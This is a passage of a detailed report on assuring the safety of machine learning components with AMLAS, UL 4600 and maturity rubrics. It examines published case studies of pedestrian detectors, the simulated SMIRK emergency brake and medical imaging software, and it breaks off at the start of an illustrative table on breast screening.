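# Industrial experience with AMLAS, UL 4600 and maturity rubrics for machine learning components

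## What AMLAS, UL 4600 and maturity rubrics ask a team to do

A machine learning (ML) component is the part of a larger system that gets its behaviour from training data instead of rules written by a programmer. A common example is a car's pedestrian detector. A neural network marks each person in the camera's pictures with a box, and other software uses the boxes to decide whether to brake. If the network misses someone, the car may hit them. If it mistakes a signpost for a person, the car may brake needlessly and the driver behind may run into it. An engineer cannot check the network's learned weights by reading them, as she would ordinary code, so a company that wants to sell the car needs another way to justify relying on the detector.

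One way is to argue, with evidence, that the pedestrian detector is safe enough. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method from the University of York, and UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, both use this approach. Under AMLAS, the developers would start from the ways a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision and turn these into measurable targets for the network. They would then record how they collected data, trained the network and tested it, so that they can argue it meets the targets. Under UL 4600, they would argue that the entire vehicle is safe, including the detector, and work through hundreds of pages of things they might have forgotten.

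The other way is to grade with a maturity rubric, a list of tests or practices with points or levels attached. The developers mark the ones they carry out and get a score for the detector or for the team that built it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Teams that follow AMLAS or UL 4600 produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers properties such as security.) A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians at dusk". Evidence is anything that supports or undermines the claim, mostly test results, logs and expert reviews. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

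Engineers in many industries draw such arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its parts. A goal holds a claim, a strategy explains how the claim breaks down into smaller ones, and a solution points to evidence. Further elements hold context, assumptions and justifications. A very small argument for the pedestrian detector could have three claims, with figures from the example requirements that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give:

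1. The detector meets its safety requirements on rural roads in daylight.
2. It identifies people in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Evidence: results on images that the developers never saw.
3. It keeps to that figure whatever the person's pose and across the expected range of light. Evidence: the same results, split by pose and light level.

Claim 1 is at the top of the diagram, with claims 2 and 3 below it. The strategy between them is to argue separately about performance and robustness. A context element links to the document that defines "rural roads in daylight", and the diagram also records the assumption that the vehicle's safety engineers derived the right requirements. A sceptical assessor can point to the step she doubts and ask, for example, why 0.93 is enough or whether the test images look like the roads where the car will drive.

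The assumption occupies a small place in the diagram, but the whole argument depends on it. AMLAS leaves its defence to the safety case for the whole vehicle. If the people who analysed the hazards (situations that could lead to harm, such as a missed pedestrian) overlooked one, a team can fill in every element for the detector and still have a worthless argument.

Most teams start these diagrams from an argument pattern, a reusable template with a fixed structure and blanks in curly brackets for the specifics, for example "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements". The team fills the blanks with its own component, documents and results. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but a template also makes any argument look complete, and Paterson and colleagues warn that reuse in the wrong setting can be dangerous.

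### The six stages of AMLAS

The 2021 AMLAS guidance divides the work into 17 activities in six stages. The team carries them out alongside development and returns to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern supplied by York.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the environment, the system and the component | Safety requirements for the component; scoping argument |
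| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the component | ML safety requirements; validation results; requirements argument |
| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements and a report justifying them; development, internal test and verification data; data generation log; validation results; data argument |
| 4. Learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | Model; development log; internal test results; learning argument |
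| 5. Verification | ML safety requirements; verification data; model | Verification results; verification log; verification argument |
| 6. Deployment | System safety requirements; environment and system descriptions; model; operational scenarios | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results; deployment argument |

Scoping begins outside ML, with the vehicle's safety engineers bringing requirements for the whole system. The team then works out which of these apply to the detector. In the example from Hawkins and colleagues, the component has to identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. This requirement would be the same if the detector didn't use a neural network. The requirements on the detector may be less demanding if a component without ML or a human driver provides a backup.

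In the requirements stage, the team translates this into quantities it can measure on the network's output. For example, a box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian, or the position may be off by at most five pixels. AMLAS always calls for requirements on performance and on robustness, where robustness means good results on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. Domain experts then review the translation, or the team simulates a system that meets the requirements and observes how it behaves.

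Paterson and colleagues use a stop sign detector to illustrate how a team might set performance thresholds. The team would first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It would then allow for how many signs the car encounters, how many camera frames show each sign, and how much distance the car needs to stop. The example requires correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres. This later becomes a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a single figure that combines missed objects, false reports and badly placed boxes. The paper does not show how to calculate the 95% from the acceptable miss rate, or the 0.90 from the 95%, and it lists how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements as an open question. A team that follows AMLAS must therefore defend its thresholds with little help in calculating them.

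The data stage has the most outputs, eight of them. The team writes requirements for four properties of the data:

- relevance: the training camera sits where the car's camera will sit, so no aerial views
- completeness: the images cover the times of day and kinds of light in which the car will drive
- accuracy: everyone who labels a half-hidden pedestrian marks the position in the same way
- balance: no important class or condition has too few samples

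A complete data set can have to cover a very large number of combinations. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations of 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion. Most practical data sets will have gaps. For instance, nobody will collect pictures of a small child running in front of a fast car. The team has to explain why each kind of gap is tolerable.

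The team also splits its data into three sets. Developers train models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. Other people gather the verification data, which the developers do not see. These people are trying to make the model fail, so they favour difficult but realistic cases.

During learning, the developers record why they chose a type of model and its settings. They then pick among the candidates that pass, weighing trade-offs such as accepting more false alarms in return for fewer missed pedestrians. If no candidate passes, they go back to the data or the requirements. Verification has to be independent of development, and every ML safety requirement needs at least one check, by testing or by mathematical proof. Proofs have limited use for camera images. According to the guidance, a proof that tiny changes to the pixels of one picture will not alter the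 output is little evidence of how the model will perform in rain.

In deployment, the last stage, the team puts the model into the car. The surrounding system has to tolerate the errors the team expects from testing, for example by using the majority result over several frames instead of trusting a single one. It also has to check that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. If the team assured the detector for daylight only, the car monitors the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

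The AMLAS guidance labels its artefacts with letters from A to HH. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), which presents an AMLAS safety case for a simulated emergency brake, describes the process as resulting in 34 artefacts. That overstates what a team produces, because only 23 of them are outputs of a stage. Six are argument patterns that York supplies, and five are inputs that must already exist, such as the system safety requirements. The number also depends on the version. Paterson and colleagues rework the deployment stage, and their list runs to JJ, or 36 artefacts. Among other changes, they replace the log of erroneous behaviour with a log of deployment assumptions and add an integration test plan. The count is also a poor guide to effort, because a one-page component description and a labelled data set that takes months to collect each count as one artefact.

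AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning done before deployment, in which a model learns from labelled examples and then stays fixed. It covers only the ML component, so the team needs other standards for the rest of the system. Users also need a basic grasp of ML, safety engineering and autonomous systems, a combination few people have.

### UL 4600

UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle. The standards body Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published it on 1 April 2020. It is a claim-based standard that lists the topics a safety case must address. UL leaves the technology to the company and sets neither pass/fail criteria nor an acceptable level of risk. Each clause is a requirement, followed by prompts in four grades from mandatory to recommended. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the topics in the 281-page first edition range from lightning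 striking a moving car to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Examples in the scope of the current edition, UL (2023), include one relevant to a pedestrian detector, in which a crowd has spilled into the street at a fire, among hoses and falling debris. A company may exclude a condition from the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work, but it must then argue that the exclusion itself creates no unacceptable risk. If the ODD leaves out snow, the safety case still has to cover unforecast snow that starts mid-trip.

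The current edition of UL 4600 is the third, dated 17 March 2023. The American National Standards Institute's web store still listed this edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent in June 2026, although UL had expected in 2020 to update the standard about once a year. The third edition mainly added examples for trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). To show conformance, experts from the development team assess the substance of the safety case, and an independent assessor audits whether it is complete and traceable. According to the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), by a principal contributor to the text, the assessor may be an employee of the same company, and a company that conforms receives no certificate. The standard covers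 the effects of biased or incomplete training data, but it assumes that no human supervises the driving. A detector in an emergency brake that only assists a driver would therefore fall largely outside UL 4600, while AMLAS would still apply to it.

### Maturity rubrics

A maturity rubric is a list of questions, drawn up once, that every team answers without having to construct an argument. It might ask whether anyone checks the training data for errors, whether the team can retrain the model and get much the same result, and whether somebody would notice if the camera images changed after launch. The answers earn points or a level. Google's ML Test Score, for example, awards points for individual tests. A manager can then compare teams, or compare one team with itself a year earlier, which is hard to do with safety cases because each is specific to its system. But a grade is not inherently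 tied to a hazard. A team could score well on every practice above and still have a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten at dusk. In the three-claim argument, that result would contradict claim 3, and the team would have to change the model, the ODD or the claim. UL 4600's graded prompts look a little like a rubric, but they do not add up to a score that shows the vehicle is safe.

### Where the published experience comes from

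Published accounts of these methods differ in what conclusions they can support. A live product tests a method hardest, because the company has to satisfy regulators and customers, and because real use can prove the safety case wrong. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI tool for prostate cancer diagnosis, already in clinical use, where issues during deployment led people to revisit the original hazard analysis. SMIRK, an emergency brake that Borg and colleagues built with engineering firms in Sweden, is a demonstrator that exists only in a simulator, so it doesn't get that kind of correction. Its safety case is public, though, while companies with a product to protect have good reasons not to publish theirs. SMIRK is therefore decent evidence of how large a safety case gets, but weaker evidence of what a manufacturer with a launch date would do.

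Interviews with manufacturers can uncover unpublished practices, but they depend on what staff remember and feel free to disclose. In a company-wide audit, one firm grades many of its own teams or models against a rubric. This produces numbers that a single case study cannot, but they all come from one company with its own tools and habits. Researchers also compare a method's clauses on paper with those of another method or standard. These comparisons can find gaps in coverage, but because nobody applies the method, they provide no information on cost or on where teams get stuck.

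The people who report on a method are often the people who wrote it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page at York, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, points to three papers that apply the method. Richard Hawkins, first author of the 2021 guidance, led the paper on a wildfire-detecting satellite. Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, who also co-wrote the guidance, co-wrote the paper on the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients. The third paper, by Borg and colleagues, applies AMLAS to SMIRK, and they believe this was the first comprehensive use of the method independent of its authors. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022), by Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, considers AMLAS for healthcare. Its authors include Habli and staff of NHS Digital and two health technology companies.

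The same pattern appears outside York. In the Mobility Engineering article, two people explain how companies should use UL 4600: Phil Koopman, its lead technical contributor, and Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the panel that approved the standard. Google staff wrote the ML Test Score and also reported how 36 Google teams fared on it.

Such reports are still useful, especially when they include the artefacts or describe something that went wrong. But authors rarely misunderstand their own instructions, and they want the method to look workable, so their accounts probably understate the confusion and hours of work that a team new to the method should expect.

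## An AMLAS safety case for a pedestrian detector

Before York published AMLAS in 2021, some of the researchers who wrote it tried an earlier version on a pedestrian detector. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at York and the car supplier Bosch, considers a self-driving car approaching a crossing in a British town. The car drives in daylight and in varying weather, and the paper assumes that people cross the road only at the crossing.

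### From a stopping distance to a data set

The work starts from one requirement on the whole car, which is that it shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. A real car must also not stop for nothing, but the authors left that requirement out. From the one they kept, they derived three demands on the detector:

- When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or close to it.
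- It misses nobody in more than one frame in five.
- It places each person within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

The paper calculates that a car at 60 km/h needs around 50 metres to stop, assuming that comfortable braking on a damp road takes off about 20 km/h every second. At that rate, however, the car would stop in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, covering only 25 metres. The other 25 metres could cover a second and a half of driving before the brakes act, but the paper mentions no such delay. The one-in-five limit is based on the camera's rate of 30 images a second and on the next component in line, which ignores a change that lasts for a single frame. The paper supports the 50 centimetres only with a judgement that this leaves a sufficient margin.

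They then wrote 14 requirements for the data and compared them with JAAD, a public collection of pedestrian videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. The cameras had a suitable resolution and position. Much else was missing:

- British types of crossing, such as pelican crossings
- people with disabilities, people of different skin colours, and anyone with an umbrella or a raincoat
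- fog, different positions of the sun, and people running
- pedestrians far enough away, since most of them are very close to the car
- pictures from a worn camera, for example one with a scratched lens

There was also little information on how the boxes around the pedestrians were drawn or checked. The videos from Eastern Europe contain no British crossings, which is easy to notice without a six-stage method. The gap in distance is less obvious, and it follows directly from the 50-metre requirement.

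The network that Gauerhof and colleagues trained on JAAD also performed poorly on small, distant figures. Its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed people over a range of false-alarm settings, was 7.5% for people 200 to 400 pixels tall with nothing in front of them and 47% for people 50 to 75 pixels tall. They could not check the one-in-five limit because they had no full system in which to run the network, and they left verification and deployment for later work. Their study therefore shows that explicit requirements expose gaps in a data set, but not that a team can close the gaps and finish the safety case.

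### An emergency brake for an empty road

Borg and colleagues did complete an AMLAS safety case, but for a much simpler road environment. Their emergency braking system, SMIRK, runs in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. The project was independent of York, although the developers of AMLAS gave the team a workshop on the method.

SMIRK assists a driver on a single-lane country road between green fields, with the sun overhead and no other traffic. The car goes no faster than 70 km/h. At most one pedestrian is present, upright, and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. The team chose this minimal ODD on purpose, so that they could complete the safety case. In operation, SMIRK goes through five steps:

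1. The radar finds an object, and the software calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, YOLOv5, an off-the-shelf object detection network, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether the object resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules weeds out the impossible, such as pedestrians in mid-air.
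5. If the combined confidence is high enough, SMIRK brakes at full power.

The team calls steps 3 and 4 the safety cage.

For the system safety requirements, which AMLAS takes as given, the team used ISO 21448, a car industry standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF covers harm that occurs even though everything works as designed, for instance because the network never learned to recognise someone in a raincoat, while the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 analyse the risks, look for the conditions that trigger them and test known dangerous scenarios. They then search for new ones, and change the design if too much risk remains.

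In SMIRK, the SOTIF work came first and produced the requirements for the whole brake. After that, the team went round both processes together, with SOTIF covering sensors, software and brakes and AMLAS covering the evidence for the ML component. Borg and colleagues found the two compatible. They could also adopt both after building a prototype and still use what the prototype had taught them, which the industry partners considered important. The fit with ISO 26262 remains untested, because the code repository, RISE's *SMIRK*, simply assumes that the surrounding development complies with it. (RISE is the Swedish research institute that hosts the project.)

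The top requirement is that SMIRK shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The two corresponding hazards are that SMIRK misses a pedestrian and that it brakes when there is no pedestrian to brake for, which the team calls ghost braking.

| | Missed pedestrian | Ghost braking |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Very high | High, possibly fatal |
| Can the driver prevent harm? | Yes, by braking | Hardly |
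| ML safety requirement | Identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under four seconds | Reject input that does not resemble the training data |
| Main numerical limit | Misses in at most 7% of images within 50 metres | False positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres |
| Data | 8 human figures, 4,928 scenarios | 5 plain shapes, 100 scenarios |
| Braking tests | 25 scenarios | 13 scenarios |

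*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which applies an ethics checklist to SMIRK, even treats ghost braking as the main hazard, based on an early workshop. This may explain why the project put so much work into the safety cage. But the ML safety requirement for ghost braking is only a stand-in for the hazard, because neither a traffic cone nor a person in clothes the network has never seen resembles the training data.

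### Borrowed thresholds

Most of SMIRK's numbers came from other sources. The required accuracy of 93% within 80 metres is an example from the AMLAS guidance. The limits of 7% for misses and 0.1% for false positives were inspired by earlier research by Jens Henriksson, SMIRK's second author. The one-in-five rule and the 50 centimetres come from Gauerhof and colleagues. The four seconds come from PeVi, an older pedestrian detection system, and the team did check this figure against braking distances at different speeds. A car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in the requirements.

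The team reports validating the 93% figure empirically, first in a feasibility study and then in system tests. This establishes that the network can reach 93%, but not that a car with such a network is safe enough. The measure is also odd, because it divides correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect network would have scored only 96.3% on the verification data.

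The five-frame figure borrowed from Gauerhof and colleagues also covers a longer time in SMIRK. They assumed 30 images a second, so five frames take a sixth of a second. SMIRK works with ten images a second, so five frames take half a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost ten metres.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, observes that Gauerhof and colleagues give reasons for their values but say little about how the values follow from safety objectives. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, derives such values for a network that warns pilots of no-entry signs on an airfield. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure of this kind once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai starts from another team's safety assessment of the warning system, which limits the ML component's failure probability to 2 in 10,000. The component processes 12 images of a sign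 and confirms the sign if it makes a detection in enough of them.

Suppose that five detections are enough. The component then fails only if the network misses the sign in at least eight of the 12 images. By the binomial formula, the component would still meet its target if the network missed the sign in about 17% of single images. The formula assumes that the images are independent, but successive pictures of the same sign are correlated. Pai therefore uses it only to set the requirement, and wants engineers to check the finished component on realistic image sequences.

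The SMIRK team could have tried something similar, but they would have had to start from an acceptable rate of missed pedestrians or collisions, and their system requirements don't include one.

### Training data without a child or a construction worker

The team wrote scripts that sent eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue past a stationary car. Each figure went through 616 scenarios with different speeds and directions, at distances of 10 to 100 metres. This filled the gap in distances that Gauerhof and colleagues had found in JAAD. Simulation also removed most of the doubt about labels, because the simulator records which pixels belong to the pedestrian. The data requirements largely follow those of the earlier paper, but the team replaced vague phrases such as "sufficient range" with "complete range" or "all".

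Negative examples, meaning images of things that are not pedestrians, were much harder to get. Objects appear in the simulator only if someone scripts them, whereas a camera on a real road records dogs, bins, signs and shadows anyway. The team used a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder. Only the cylinder went into the development data, where it appears in 0.23% of the images, but the team found even these few images essential for teaching the network to tell shapes from people. Borg and colleagues say that how to write requirements for negative examples in synthetic data is an open question.

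Because the figures were so few and varied so little, the team never used the same one in two data sets:

- development data: a casually dressed man, a man in business clothes, a woman in business casual, and the cylinder
- internal test data: a casually dressed woman, a man in business casual, the sphere and the cone
- verification data: a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, the cube and the pyramid

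This makes verification a demanding test, because the network was trained without any examples of children or construction workers. It also weakens the safety case's claim that the data are balanced by age and gender. The evidence for that claim is the proportions across all eight figures, of which 12.5% are children, but the development data contain no children. An assessor could reasonably object that balance matters most in the data used to train the network.

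Another weak spot is the formula for choosing between trained networks, which depends on how well the predicted box fits the true one. Testers divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and count a detection as correct if the result is at least 0.5. The standard YOLOv5 formula gives 10% of the weight to average precision at this threshold and 90% to an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it favours networks that draw very exact boxes. The SMIRK team used only average precision at 0.5 because it is easier to explain in a safety case.

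Both formulas combine misses, false positives and the fit of the boxes into a single number. Neither treats a missed child differently from a missed adult, so a team could pick a network that is better on average but worse for children without discussing it. The formula could include fairness or distance, but then fewer people would understand it. Borg and colleagues kept it simple, and they advise teams to agree on the trade-off before choosing a network.

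### What it cost to remove the false positives

In these tests, a false positive is any predicted box that fits too poorly, including boxes around real people. In one example from the paper, the network finds the pedestrian but draws a box that is much too large, so the detection counts as false even though braking would have been the right response. Newcomers found this confusing, so the team used "false positive" only for the network's output and "ghost braking" for cases where the car wrongly brakes.

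The limit of 0.1% allows one false positive per 1,000 images. To meet it, the team used part of the development data to adjust the confidence the network needs to report a pedestrian. The network was then tested on shapes it had not been trained on. On the 105,588 internal test images within 80 metres, it produced 444 false positives, compared with the 105 allowed. Most were cones and spheres mistaken for people. On the 158,066 verification images in the same range, it produced 330 false positives, compared with the 158 allowed. About half of these were pyramids and half were children whose bounding boxes fitted poorly.

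| | Limit | Network alone | With out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives within 80 m, internal test data | 0.1% | 444 (0.42%) | 13 (0.012%) |
| False positives within 80 m, verification data | 0.1% | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Misses within 50 m, internal test data | 7% | 173 (0.28%) | 193 (0.31%) |
| Misses within 50 m, verification data | 7% | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |

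Even the 0.42% makes the network look better than it was, because nearly all the images show a pedestrian. Only about 4,100 of the 105,588 images have no pedestrian, and the network reported one in roughly 430 of those, or about one in ten. With a more realistic mix of objects, the network would have a far higher false-positive rate per image.

The out-of-distribution detector fixed this. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. Because it learned from the training images, it rebuilds familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly, and SMIRK rejects an object if the error is too large. The detector rejected every shape in both data sets. The remaining 13 and 23 false positives were real pedestrians with poorly fitting boxes, so no false positives relevant to ghost braking remained.

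The price was more missed pedestrians. On the verification data, misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927 in 92,592 images, almost eighteenfold, though still well below the limit of 7%. (One table in the paper gives 2,972 misses, but the other figures in that row add up only with 2,927. The higher number belongs to the 80-metre range.)

On the internal test data, however, the same detector had added only 20 misses. The construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data, accounts for 92% of the misses added there. The detector raised the misses for men from 54 to 2,600. For the woman they rose from 74 to 87, and for the child from 4,126 to 4,329, most of them beyond 80 metres. Nothing in the development data looked like the construction worker, so the detector did what the second ML safety requirement calls for.

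All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres. Since every figure went through the same scenarios, SMIRK must have missed the construction worker in roughly 8% to 9% of his images in that range, which is over the 7% limit. The team applied the limits separately to children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found that SMIRK met them. They report no such check for the construction worker, and he doesn't appear in their log of erroneous behaviour. Yet one of the robustness requirements is that SMIRK shall identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and one would expect to meet road workers on a country road.

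SMIRK also falls short of the one-in-five rule as written. The rule requires that in 99% of all sequences of five images, SMIRK miss a pedestrian at most once. With the detector switched on, 2.3% of the sequences in the verification data broke the rule. The paper counts this as a pass because its results tables allow 3% instead of 1%. The network alone broke the rule in 0.13% of sequences, which is within both limits.

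The detector also could not reliably separate cylinders from people at close range, probably because few training images show anyone that near, so the team switched it off for objects less than ten metres away. Given the whole image, it showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, which would have helped show that the car had left its ODD, but it missed cones because they take up so little of the picture. The team therefore gave it only the contents of the predicted box, stretched to the usual proportions of a pedestrian. This works for cones but leaves out the weather. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so if it wrongly rejects a real person, the error lasts for the rest of the encounter.

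### Collisions in two of 25 braking tests

The team also tested the complete brake in the simulator, varying the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the speed of the car. They reduced the resulting 2,430 combinations to 25 with a pairwise testing tool. Pairwise testing is based on the idea that many faults depend on two factors at once, so a small set of tests can find them if it includes every pair of values. The 25 scenarios cannot include every pair, although Borg and colleagues write that they do. Six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs, and only one of the 25 pedestrians moves straight towards the car.

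SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before it hit her. In the other, she ran straight towards the car from 20 metres away, and it hit her at 15.99 metres per second, having started at 16. This is strange because the car lost much more speed over a shorter distance in the first collision, and the paper does not explain it. Both scenarios still count as passes because the test only requires SMIRK to start braking.

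SMIRK did not brake for any of the shapes in the 13 scenarios on ghost braking. It also passed when the team repeated the scenarios with their numerical values randomly changed by up to 10%. The slowest image took 52 milliseconds to process, within the required limit of 100. The construction worker appears in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios and SMIRK braked for him each time, so these tests did not reveal the rejections seen in the image data.

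The radar is the least realistic part of the tests. The team gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and gave all shapes one simple signature meant for a sphere. The radar determines when SMIRK uses the camera image, and the team acknowledges that better signatures might have changed the results.

### What the finished argument depends on

The safety case claims that the pedestrian detector meets its share of the system's safety requirements within the ODD. The supporting argument relies on test results for performance and robustness to address missed pedestrians, and on the safety cage to address ghost braking. A third claim is that the ML safety requirements correctly translate what the system needs. The evidence for this claim is a formal inspection by people from the project's own organisations, so the borrowed thresholds depend on the judgement of the people who adopted them.

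The argument ultimately relies on the driver. If the safety cage rejects an object, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the driver in control. The team considers this acceptable because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK has missed. But no driver took part in the tests, and nobody measured whether one would react in time. In a car without a driver, this part of the argument would fail, and the 2,927 misses would be much harder to accept.

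The simulator also makes some claims too easy to support, such as the claim that the test platform represents the platform on which the system will run, since SMIRK uses the same simulator for both. SOTIF's search for unknown dangers is weakened most, because no unforeseen object can appear in a scene that contains only what the team scripted. The tests use a fixed grid of values, and the team left automated searches for difficult cases to later work. The team expects the data and deployment stages to change most for a real vehicle. The ODD excludes rain, darkness, groups of people, other cars, and anyone sitting or lying on the road. RISE forbids any use of SMIRK in real vehicles.

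The exercise still has value. An outsider can find the problem with the construction worker only because the team published its results for each group. Borg and colleagues themselves stress how large the safety case became even for such a restricted road.

### Later use, and a test in fog

*SMIRK* (Socha, Borg and Henriksson, 2022) offers the software and its training data to researchers who work on testing and requirements. Signs of reuse are modest. The software's listing on the index Ecosyste.ms, *smirk*, shows 16 stars, four copies by other users and no new code for over two years. Researchers still cite both SMIRK papers, for example in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), a paper on reusable safety arguments for driving models that combine vision, language and action.

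A separate experiment gives some idea of how such a detector performs outside SMIRK's ideal conditions. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, built a pedestrian braking system in CARLA, another driving simulator, using the same small version of YOLOv5 but not SMIRK or AMLAS. Their network had been trained on ordinary photographs rather than simulator images, which by itself makes the task harder. It consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. In moderate fog it again missed the children and sometimes detected adults late, although the team ran only five tests for each. The system also braked late for at least one pedestrian in bright clothes.

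The remedies had side effects. A larger network was more accurate but took 28% longer per image, and at short distances the car braked too late. Changing the network and its thresholds reduced missed children but led to more unnecessary braking. SMIRK had the same trade-off in the opposite direction. Further training on 1,000 examples of children worked much better. In normal weather, it cut the collision rate in the previously failed scenarios from 100% to zero. Training on 50 examples of past failures had almost no effect.

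Bennaceur and colleagues also changed how the car brakes. SMIRK brakes either fully or not at all, whereas their car starts to brake gently once the network's confidence reaches 30% and brakes fully above 85%. Without retraining, this change reduced collisions with children from every run to two runs in 25.

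## Safety arguments for medical imaging: breast screening and prostate biopsies

Unlike SMIRK, which has only ever run in a simulator, software that reads medical images is used in hospitals on real patients' scans and tissue samples. In England it is subject to two clinical safety standards as well as medical device rules. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other care organisations that use it. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks in proportion to the product, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer, usually a clinician, to oversee the work. Hospitals have similar duties and must write their own safety case under DCB0160.

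One product can therefore have two safety justifications, one from the manufacturer, which knows the model, and one from the hospital, which knows what happens to the patient before and after the software runs. Both standards contain little guidance on ML, and NHS England lists AI among the technologies whose risks the current versions do not adequately address.

### Eye scans and the argument from accuracy

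Researchers at York applied structured arguments to medical imaging before they published AMLAS. *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis Using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019) presents an assurance case for a system that reads three-dimensional retinal scans and recommends one of four kinds of referral. The case is based entirely on the published results of another team, which had used patient data from Moorfields Eye Hospital.

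In this system, one network turns the scan into a map of the eye's tissues and another analyses the map. Picardi and Habli support the claim that the system works with two different scanners by citing areas under the ROC curve of 99.21% and 99.93% for urgent referrals. This measure is the chance that the system ranks a random urgent case above a random non-urgent one. They support the claim that it performs as well as experts by citing a comparison with four retina specialists and four optometrists. When the experts had only the scans, the system matched the best two and beat the other six. When they also had retinal photographs and clinical notes, it matched the best five and beat the other three.

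From this case they sketched an argument pattern with a central performance claim and seven slots around it: the technology, the clinical setting, the training, validation and test data, the benchmark, and the results. *A Pattern for Arguing the Assurance of Machine Learning* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) presented a pattern for medical diagnosis systems in general. The seven slots help a reviewer ask whether the test patients resemble those in her own clinic, or how experienced the benchmark experts were. But the retinal argument contains no hazards, and Picardi and Habli acknowledge that it does not directly address patient safety. A team could fill every slot without checking whether the patients the network gets wrong are those about to lose their sight.

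### Two manufacturers and the missing step

Manufacturers reasoned in a similar way. In *Review of the AMLAS Methodology for Application in Healthcare*, Laher and colleagues (2022) took two manufacturers through AMLAS stage by stage and compared the method with their existing practices. The firms are labelled A and B in the paper. One made software that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, and the other made a model that predicts which patients will need unplanned hospital care.

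The University of York reports on its page about the project that AMLAS aligns closely with practice. The important mismatch was in the first two stages, where AMLAS calls for deriving ML requirements from system safety requirements. Both firms instead started from the metric and inferred that their product was safe because it was accurate.

Every later stage of AMLAS builds on that derivation, so without it even careful work loses much of its value as safety evidence:

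- **Data.** A firm can check its images thoroughly, but it has no safety requirement from which to decide which patients and conditions the images must cover.
- **Learning.** Developers will tend to pick the model with the best average score, because nothing tells them which errors do the most harm.
- **Verification.** Independent testers can confirm that the model reaches 90%, but not that 90% is enough.
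- **Deployment.** The hospital inherits an accuracy figure to watch. In screening this is slow to check, because a missed cancer may not come to light for years.

SMIRK's borrowed thresholds were a milder form of the same problem, since its team had at least started from hazards.

The review covered only two firms, and companies that agree to such a review may well take safety more seriously than most. Because it compared existing practice with AMLAS, it is good evidence of a gap in how these manufacturers reasoned, but it cannot show what a full AMLAS safety case would have changed in either product.

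### How a good average can hide a dangerous group

To see why the missing step matters, suppose a test set contains 1,000 women with breast cancer, of whom 100 have very dense breast tissue. Dense tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram. The software's sensitivity is the share of these cancers that it finds.

| Invented figures | Cancers | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
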